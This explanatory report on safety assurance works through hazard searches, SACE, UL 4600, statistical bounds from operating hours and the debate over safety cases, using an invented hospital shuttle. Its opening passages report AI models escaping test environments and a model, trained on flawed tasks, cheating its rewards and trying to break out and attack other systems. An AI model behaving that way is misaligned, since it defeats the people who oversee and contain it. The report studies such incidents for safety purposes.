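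An organised search can find hazards that earlier tests missed, as Anthropic's did in 2026. After OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its own models had escaped a test environment, Anthropic began to review 141,006 test runs and identified three incidents within days. It found a fourth in August, while gathering records for METR, an independent evaluator. It then widened the search to about 481 million records and found no other case of similar severity.

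But the search began because another company had published its mistakes, and by then the earliest incident had gone unnoticed for about six months. A management system could require staff to review other companies' incidents and check test records continuously. Anthropic does not attribute its search to ISO/IEC 42001, so the episode is stronger evidence for the value of searching than for the value of the certificate.

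Some experimental evidence also supports one kind of control, which is checking the practice tasks used in reinforcement learning. A badly designed task can let a model earn its reward by cheating. In April 2026 Anthropic stopped changes to its practice tasks for about a month and flagged more than 10% of those in use for problems, including opportunities to cheat. To find out what such checks prevent, it trained a model on 80 flawed sets of tasks. In simulations, that model tried to break out of its test environment and attack other systems. The same model before this training, and several of the company's public models, did not misbehave to the same degree.

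This suggests that checking the practice tasks prevents some dangerous behaviour, and a management standard could require such checks. The experiment concentrated flaws that would normally be spread among many sound tasks, so it does not measure how much the ordinary checks achieve. The checks also depend on the people who review the warnings. Anthropic found that its reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, which left flawed tasks in use for longer, and an audit of the written procedure alone would not reveal such mistakes.

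There is no direct evidence of the value of ISO/IEC 42001 certification. There seems to be no published comparison of incident rates at certified and uncertified AI companies, and the standard is probably too new for a good one. BSI cites a survey in which 63% of senior leaders said they would trust AI tools more if an outside organisation validated them, but the survey did not test whether that trust is justified. Wolny and colleagues favour safety cases, the competing approach, but accept that the empirical evidence for their value is also weak.

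A reader can still learn a good deal by asking what a company has found in the hazard search covered by its certificate. The shuttle's maker could ask the detector's supplier which hazards it added to its risk assessment in the past year, how it discovered each one and what it changed in response. If the supplier has added nothing since its first audit, the maker should find out whether anyone has been looking for new hazards.

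## How to argue safety where no standard covers the hazard

When a search finds a hazard that no standard addresses, the safety case needs its own argument that the hazard is under control. It also needs an argument about the hazards the search has missed.

### Three branches

The writer can divide the main claim according to how much people know about each hazard. For the invented hospital shuttle, that claim might be that release 4.2 is acceptably safe to carry passengers on the hospital's roads at up to 25 km/h.

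| Branch | Example | What the argument has to show | Suitable evidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Covered hazards | A controller chip fails and the brakes stop working | The standard's measures control the hazard in this vehicle | Results for each clause, and confirmation that the standard's assumptions hold |
| Uncovered hazards | The shuttle blocks an ambulance | Measures chosen for this hazard control it well enough | Tests and simulations of those measures, rules agreed with the hospital, records from similar vehicles |
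| Unidentified hazards | None yet | Few remain, and people would notice one before it did much harm | The quality of the search, the rate of new discoveries, operating hours, limits on deployment, monitoring |

The uncovered and unidentified hazards together make up the uncovered risk in the formula for residual risk, so better compliance reduces neither.

A standard covers a hazard only if one of its clauses prescribes a measure against it. ISO 21448 therefore doesn't cover a remote assistant's wrong answer, because it only requires a search for such problems.

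Hawkins recommends separating the argument that a risk is under control from the reasons for trusting that argument. For example, "The shuttle can clear the lane in ten seconds" is about the risk, while "Qualified engineers ran the test" is a reason for trusting the result. Mixing the two tends to produce long, rambling cases in which the reader loses track of the hazards. Most certificates for companies and their processes are reasons for trust, and a writer who treats them that way will quickly see whether the rest of the case shows how the hazard itself is controlled.

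### The York method for autonomous systems

*Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) describes a University of York process that helps developers argue for safety where no standard covers a hazard. The process has eight stages that run alongside ordinary safety engineering. Each stage ends with a template argument, which developers fill in with their own claims and evidence. The blocked ambulance can serve as an example, with invented details.

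In stage 1, the developers define what the system does by itself, where it will do it and which scenarios it will meet there. The description needs enough detail, because listing only "people" can hide the difference between adults and children, and listing only "vehicles" would hide the ambulance. The developers also have to include encounters unrelated to the system's task.

In stage 2, analysts go through each decision the system makes in a scenario. They compare the real situation with what the software has detected, and work out the result of each option. For example, the shuttle may have stopped at a crossing for a pedestrian, with a lay-by beside it.

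| Ambulance behind the shuttle? | What the software has detected | Decision | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yes | An ambulance | Wait in the lane | The shuttle blocks the ambulance |
| Yes | An ambulance | Drive on | The shuttle may hit the pedestrian |
| Yes | An ambulance | Pull into the lay-by | Safe, if the lay-by is empty |
| Yes | Nothing | Wait in the lane | The shuttle blocks the ambulance |
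| No | An ambulance | Pull into the lay-by | A short delay, and a possible collision with a cyclist |

The developers then describe each hazardous scenario as a situation and a decision. For example, the shuttle is waiting at a crossing when an ambulance comes up behind it, and the shuttle stays in the lane. They leave out what the software detected because that is only one possible cause of the decision, just as a wrong prediction was only one cause of Waymo's school-bus problem.

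Stage 3 produces the "safe operating concept", a set of requirements for behaviour that an observer could see from outside the vehicle. One requirement might be that the shuttle leaves the lane within 10 seconds when an ambulance approaches with its siren on, without entering an occupied crossing. The developers can also define a reduced operating domain for bad conditions. If the siren detector fails, for example, the shuttle might keep off the ambulance route.

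The next three stages repeat at each level of the design. In stage 4, the developers divide the requirement among the components, perhaps allowing 2 seconds to detect the siren, 1 to plan and 7 to manoeuvre. They have to justify that the component requirements preserve the intent of the original. If the hospital's ambulances switch off their sirens at night, the siren detector could always meet its requirement while the shuttle still blocked ambulances, so someone has to go back and correct the requirement.

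In stage 5, they justify the design. For example, they explain that they backed up the siren detector with a camera that looks for blue lights because a second microphone would fail in the same wind. In stage 6, they look for dangerous things the system could do while meeting every requirement. SACE suggests prompts, including "erroneous but credible". An echo from a building could cause this kind of error by making the siren seem to come from in front of the shuttle.

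Stage 7 deals with operation outside the intended conditions. The shuttle has to recognise when it is leaving them, which can be difficult when rain turns gradually to sleet and then snow. It also needs a strategy for minimising risk once it has left. On this road, stopping the vehicle, as many designers would choose to do, creates the hazard the argument is about. If the shuttle hands over to a person instead, that driver may need around 35 seconds to steer steadily after taking control, according to Hawkins and colleagues.

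In stage 8, revised in the July 2026 version, the developers choose among tests, simulation and mathematical proof, and explain why their choice is sufficient. They could drive an ambulance up behind the shuttle on a closed road, which is realistic but slow. Simulation can cover thousands of combinations of traffic and weather, provided somebody shows that the simulated siren and pedestrians behave enough like real ones. A proof covers every case in a mathematical model, but it applies to the real shuttle only to the extent that the model is accurate.

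SACE covers only work before deployment and a single autonomous system, and it assumes that "sufficiently safe" has already been defined. Defining it is hard. When the UK Law Commission asked the public whether a self-driving car should be as safe as a competent and careful driver, as safe as a driver who causes no accidents, or safer than the average driver, no option won a majority. The guidance relies on short illustrations, so it does not show that systems developed with SACE have fewer accidents.

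### Hazards that involve other organisations

The shuttle's maker cannot control the ambulance hazard alone, because the hospital decides where vehicles park and when ambulances use their sirens. Robotaxis have already obstructed emergency services many times. *A modular risk concept for complex systems* (McGeorge and Glomsrud, 2025) uses these incidents as an example of a risk that arises partly at the level of the city, and proposes handling such risks with "assurance contracts". These contracts match each party's guarantees with what the others assume, as do the linked assurance cases that Adler and Klaes propose for suppliers.

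The maker might guarantee that no ambulance waits more than 10 seconds, assuming the lay-bys are empty. A reviewer can then ask whether the guarantee could fail even if every assumption is true, as it could if the shuttle broke down. The reviewer can also ask whether an assumption could be false even if the party responsible for it keeps its promise. For example, the hospital might keep its promise that staff will not park in the lay-bys, while delivery drivers park there every morning.

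McGeorge and Glomsrud, of the assurance company DNV, adopted this approach after trying to write a single safety case for an autonomous ferry. The argument needed too many parts with too many dependencies, and some of the companies involved did not want to disclose their details to the others. Their paper describes that experience and does not compare accident rates.

### UL 4600

UL 4600 is an American safety standard for autonomous products, first published in 2020. It requires a safety case for the product's whole life but does not prescribe the design. One company could detect ambulances by their sirens and another could receive a radio signal from them, as long as each justified its choice. Wagner and Carlan (2024) explain in *The Open Autonomy Safety Case Framework* that the standard prompts engineers with questions like "Have you considered this?"

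These prompts make it harder to omit a topic by accident. If a prompt concerns emergency vehicles, the shuttle's maker has to deal with the ambulance or explain why it does not matter. But UL 4600 includes only topics its writers thought of, and a developer can consider a hazard and still control it badly. A claim of compliance with UL 4600 is therefore much less informative than the safety case behind it, which a reviewer should ask to see.

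UL 4600 also requires a plan for monitoring whether the claims remain true in service. This requirement allows for hazards that neither the standard's writers nor the developer foresaw.

### What hours without harm can show

Operating experience is useful evidence about unidentified hazards, because a harmful event counts whatever caused it. Suppose harmful events occur randomly at a constant average rate of r per hour. The probability of no harmful events in n hours is e^(−rn), which falls to 5% when rn is about 3. A trial of n hours without harm therefore gives a 95% upper confidence bound of about 3/n on r. If r were higher, a trial of that length would produce at least one harmful event more than 95% of the time.

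On this basis, 300,000 hours without harm support a claim of at most 1 harmful event per 100,000 hours. The table shows how long ten shuttles, each running 12 hours a day, would need.

| Hours without harm | Upper bound per million hours | Time needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10,000 | 300 events | 12 weeks |
| 300,000 | 10 events | Almost 7 years |
| 1,500,000 | 2 events | 34 years |

The last row corresponds to the target of 2 events per million hours in the earlier braking example. A hospital is unlikely to wait 34 years, so operating hours can rarely be sufficient evidence on their own before full service begins. If one harmful event occurs, the bound rises to about 4.7/n, so a trial planned to allow for one event would need about 474,000 hours to support the claim of 1 in 100,000.

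The calculation depends on several assumptions:

- The rate stays constant, so the software and the roads stay the same.
- The hours are independent. Ten shuttles caught in the same storm are not ten separate tests.
- The trial resembles the service. If a safety driver prevented five collisions, "no harm" describes the shuttle with that driver and not without one.
- People notice and record every harmful event. A patient who arrived late because the shuttle blocked an ambulance might appear only in the hospital's records.

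### How often something new happens

The second calculation uses events that harmed nobody, which are far more common. The developers record every hard stop, request for help and intervention, and sort these events by cause. The Good-Turing estimate, named after the mathematicians I. J. Good and Alan Turing, gives the probability that the next event will be of a type nobody has seen:

Probability of a new type = number of types seen exactly once ÷ total number of events

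If the record contains 10,000 events and 40 types have occurred only once, the estimated chance that the next event will be of a new type is 40 ÷ 10,000, or 0.4%. This is the chance that an event picked at random from the record is the only one of its type, and so would have been new to a record of the other 9,999.

If the shuttles record an event every five hours on average, a new type should appear about every 1,250 hours. The maker can use this figure to plan its engineers' work, but not to predict how serious the next new type will be. It could be a balloon that makes the shuttle slow down or a child on a sledge that the shuttle fails to detect.

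This estimate also assumes that the events are independent and come from a stable mix of causes. Suppose one faulty sensor produced 5,000 of the 10,000 events. After engineers repair it, the estimate for the remaining causes is 40 ÷ 5,000, or 0.8%. Twice as large a share of the shuttle's future events will be surprises, although the shuttle is no more dangerous than before.

The estimate also depends on how engineers sort their observations into types. If they count plastic bags, newspapers and leaves as separate types, more types will occur only once than if they count them all as "harmless objects". They should fix the categories before looking at the results, or they could lower the estimate by merging categories.

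### When the system or its use changes

Both calculations describe the system and conditions that produced the record, and the system or the conditions can change suddenly. The miles Waymo's cars drove before August 2025 could not show how the new prediction method would behave around school buses.

A change of use can do the same without any change to the software. Suppose the shuttles ran for 300,000 hours without harm, but only 1% of that time, or 3,000 hours, was in snow. The bound for snow alone is then 1 event per 1,000 hours. If the maker sells the same shuttle to a hospital where it snows 20% of the time, the overall rate there could be as high as 1 event per 5,000 hours without contradicting the record, which is 20 times the rate the original figure appeared to support.

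After changing a system, the maker has to argue that the hours it operated before the change are still evidence of safety. This is easy for a new seat fabric, but with new prediction software it is safer to restart the count of hours for every behaviour that depends on predictions, and to use recorded journeys to check how the new version would have responded. McGeorge and Glomsrud reject integrity levels for a similar reason. They argue that technology and its uses change too fast for past experience to show that a given level of rigour is enough.

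### Limited deployment

Since neither calculation can give strong assurance at launch, the maker has to limit the harm an unidentified hazard could do. Starting with a few vehicles helps less than it seems to, because after n hours without harm, the rate of harmful events could still be as high as 3/n per hour. If the next stage also lasts n hours, the maker could expect up to three harmful events. To keep that figure no higher than 0.3, the next stage could last only a tenth of the total hours so far, so growth would be very slow.

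It is therefore usually better to begin where a surprise would do little damage. The shuttles could run at walking pace with an attendant on board, on a route that no ambulance uses. Wagner and Carlan mention routes that avoid school zones, bicycle lanes and crowded districts. The maker can then remove the restrictions one at a time. Each removal needs its own argument, because experience at walking pace is weak evidence of safety at 25 km/h.

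Wagner and Carlan's framework bases the argument for an early launch on testing, rigorous engineering, safety culture and feedback from service. They warn against accepting low quality at launch and relying on later updates to fix the faults. Their employer, Edge Case Research, sells help with safety cases. The framework is a proposal based on industry experience, with no controlled test of its results.

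### Monitoring and reopening the case

Evidence collected before launch supports a claim. A safety performance indicator, in UL 4600's terms, is a measurement that can reveal that the claim has become false. Wagner and Carlan distinguish lagging indicators, such as crashes and near misses, from leading ones, such as sensor failures, which can give a warning before anyone is hurt. The shuttle's maker might choose these, with invented limits:

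| Claim | Limit | Response if exceeded |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Shuttles do not delay ambulances | No ambulance waits more than 10 seconds | Take shuttles off the ambulance route the same day |
| The lay-bys are empty when needed | Blocked on at most 2% of passes | Ask the hospital to enforce the parking rules, and recalculate the delay |
| Remote assistants answer correctly | At most 1 wrong answer per 1,000 in checked recordings | Require a second assistant to confirm |
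| Surprises are becoming rarer | At most one new type of event a month | Stop adding routes and repeat the hazard search |

The maker should set the limits and responses before launch, when nobody yet has a reason to explain away a bad result. It should also name a person who can stop the service without the sales department's approval. Wagner and Carlan suggest that a violation may justify grounding the whole fleet while engineers find the cause. They admit that defining good indicators takes a lot of work, and that companies will find it hard to weigh safety against keeping the service running.

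Monitoring is useless if the safety case stays closed. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS*, would review a hazard analysis periodically, after an update to any safety-related component, and when new information about threats appears. For the shuttle, a fuller list of triggers would be:

- a change to the software or hardware, including one made by a supplier;
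- a new route, season, type of passenger or time of day;
- an indicator beyond its limit;
- a serious incident with a similar vehicle anywhere;
- a new edition of a standard that the case cites;
- a year without a review.

If each claim in the assurance case lists the assumptions and evidence it depends on, the team can find the claims a change affects and revisit only those. After a change to the siren detector, for example, the team would reopen the argument about ambulances but not the one about fire-resistant seats.

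### The case against safety cases

A safety case, like a standard, can miss a hazard. Britain's Royal Air Force lost a Nimrod aircraft over Afghanistan in 2006, even though the aircraft had a safety case. Charles Haddon-Cave's *Nimrod Review* of 2009, which Hawkins quotes, called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" and found that it had missed the key dangers. The review concluded that a safety case prepared with proper skill and care would have prevented the loss.

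Nancy Leveson of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who developed STPA, thinks the problem lies deeper than poor workmanship. After studying safety cases for the US commission on the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, she examined them critically in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (Leveson, 2011). Leveson (2014) summarised the objections in *NYTimes*, an email discussion among safety engineers. The most important is confirmation bias. People who set out to argue that a system is safe look for evidence that it is and tend to overlook other evidence. Reviewers who follow their argument can make the same mistake. Leveson's testimony in the MIT Energy Initiative's *risk management in the oil and gas industry* describes companies where employees write elaborate arguments for safety and do little to achieve it.

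Leveson also doubts that regulators have the expertise and staff to review safety cases. Inspectors have to judge whatever argument the company chooses, which takes more expertise than checking a fixed list. In 2014 Norway had about 100 specialists for 105 offshore installations, while the United States had about 60 inspectors for 3,500. Leveson adds that some American companies wanted safety cases because they hoped to escape strict procedures.

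Peter Wilkinson, who regulated offshore oil and gas in Britain in the 1990s and helped to develop its safety case regime, defends the regime in *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper*. He accepts that confirmation bias is a danger, which he says is why the British and Australian systems rely so heavily on rigorous challenge by the regulator. That is a good answer where the regulator has enough staff, but it does not help much in a country with one inspector for every 58 installations, or for a new technology that few inspectors understand.

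Fixed rules do not remove the bias either. In the email discussion, Peter Ladkin (2014) asked why the engineers who check civil aircraft for compliance would not suffer from it too. The Boeing 737 MAX suggests they can, since Boeing and its regulator, working under a largely prescriptive system, both accepted convenient assumptions about pilots.

Hawkins tries to counter the bias while the assurance case is still being written. At each step, the writers must record the most serious defeaters they can think of and decide how to respond. They can rebut a defeater, change the system or the argument, give reasons for confidence, add a claim about how people will operate the system, or monitor for problems. In an example about an insulin pump, the hazard list contains low blood sugar, high blood sugar and infection. The writers ask whether the list is complete and, from experience with earlier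 pumps, find a fourth hazard, an allergic reaction to the pump's materials. Independent reviewers also examine the case at several points in its development.

The example explains the method well but does not test it. It also relies on records of earlier pumps to identify the missing hazard, and a completely new product would have none. Developers who choose their own defeaters may pick ones they can easily defeat, so the independent review is still necessary.

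#### Evidence for the replies

There is little evidence that safety cases work. Wilkinson cites a 2003 review by the consultancy Vectra, which found good support for the view that Britain's offshore safety case rules improved how companies identified and controlled hazards. Some companies had never before examined their operations so systematically. But Vectra reviewed literature on the *perceived* benefits of the rules, so its findings are mostly about what people in the industry believed. Wilkinson also disputes Leveson's claim that offshore oil and other industries with safety cases have had much higher accident rates, because Leveson gives no source for it. Major accidents are too rare, and countries differ in too many ways, for a simple comparison of accident rates to show whether safety cases work.

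Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, reports research showing that producing a safety case free of confirmation bias is extremely difficult or even impossible. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, who work on safety cases themselves, call this a credible objection to safety cases. They add that nobody has shown whether most other safety activities are effective or worth their cost.

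Andrew Rae, then at the University of York, suggested in the same discussion that researchers could at least test which errors reviewers catch, whether an explicit argument helps them, and how much worse they perform if somebody first leads them to expect a safe system. Rae saw no reason why safety cases, done properly, should be worse than fixed rules, but was not convinced that any industry consistently does them properly. Rae compared them to a car that is very safe below 40 mph but that everyone drives at 50, and wrote that at some point one has to stop calling such a car safe.

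Until such studies exist, a reviewer can look for signs that the challenges to a particular case were genuine. The record should show who raised each defeater, when, and what changed as a result. If the shuttle's safety case lists 60 defeaters and the maker rebutted all of them without changing the vehicle, the route or the operating rules, the reviewer should ask someone with no stake in the launch to challenge the case again.
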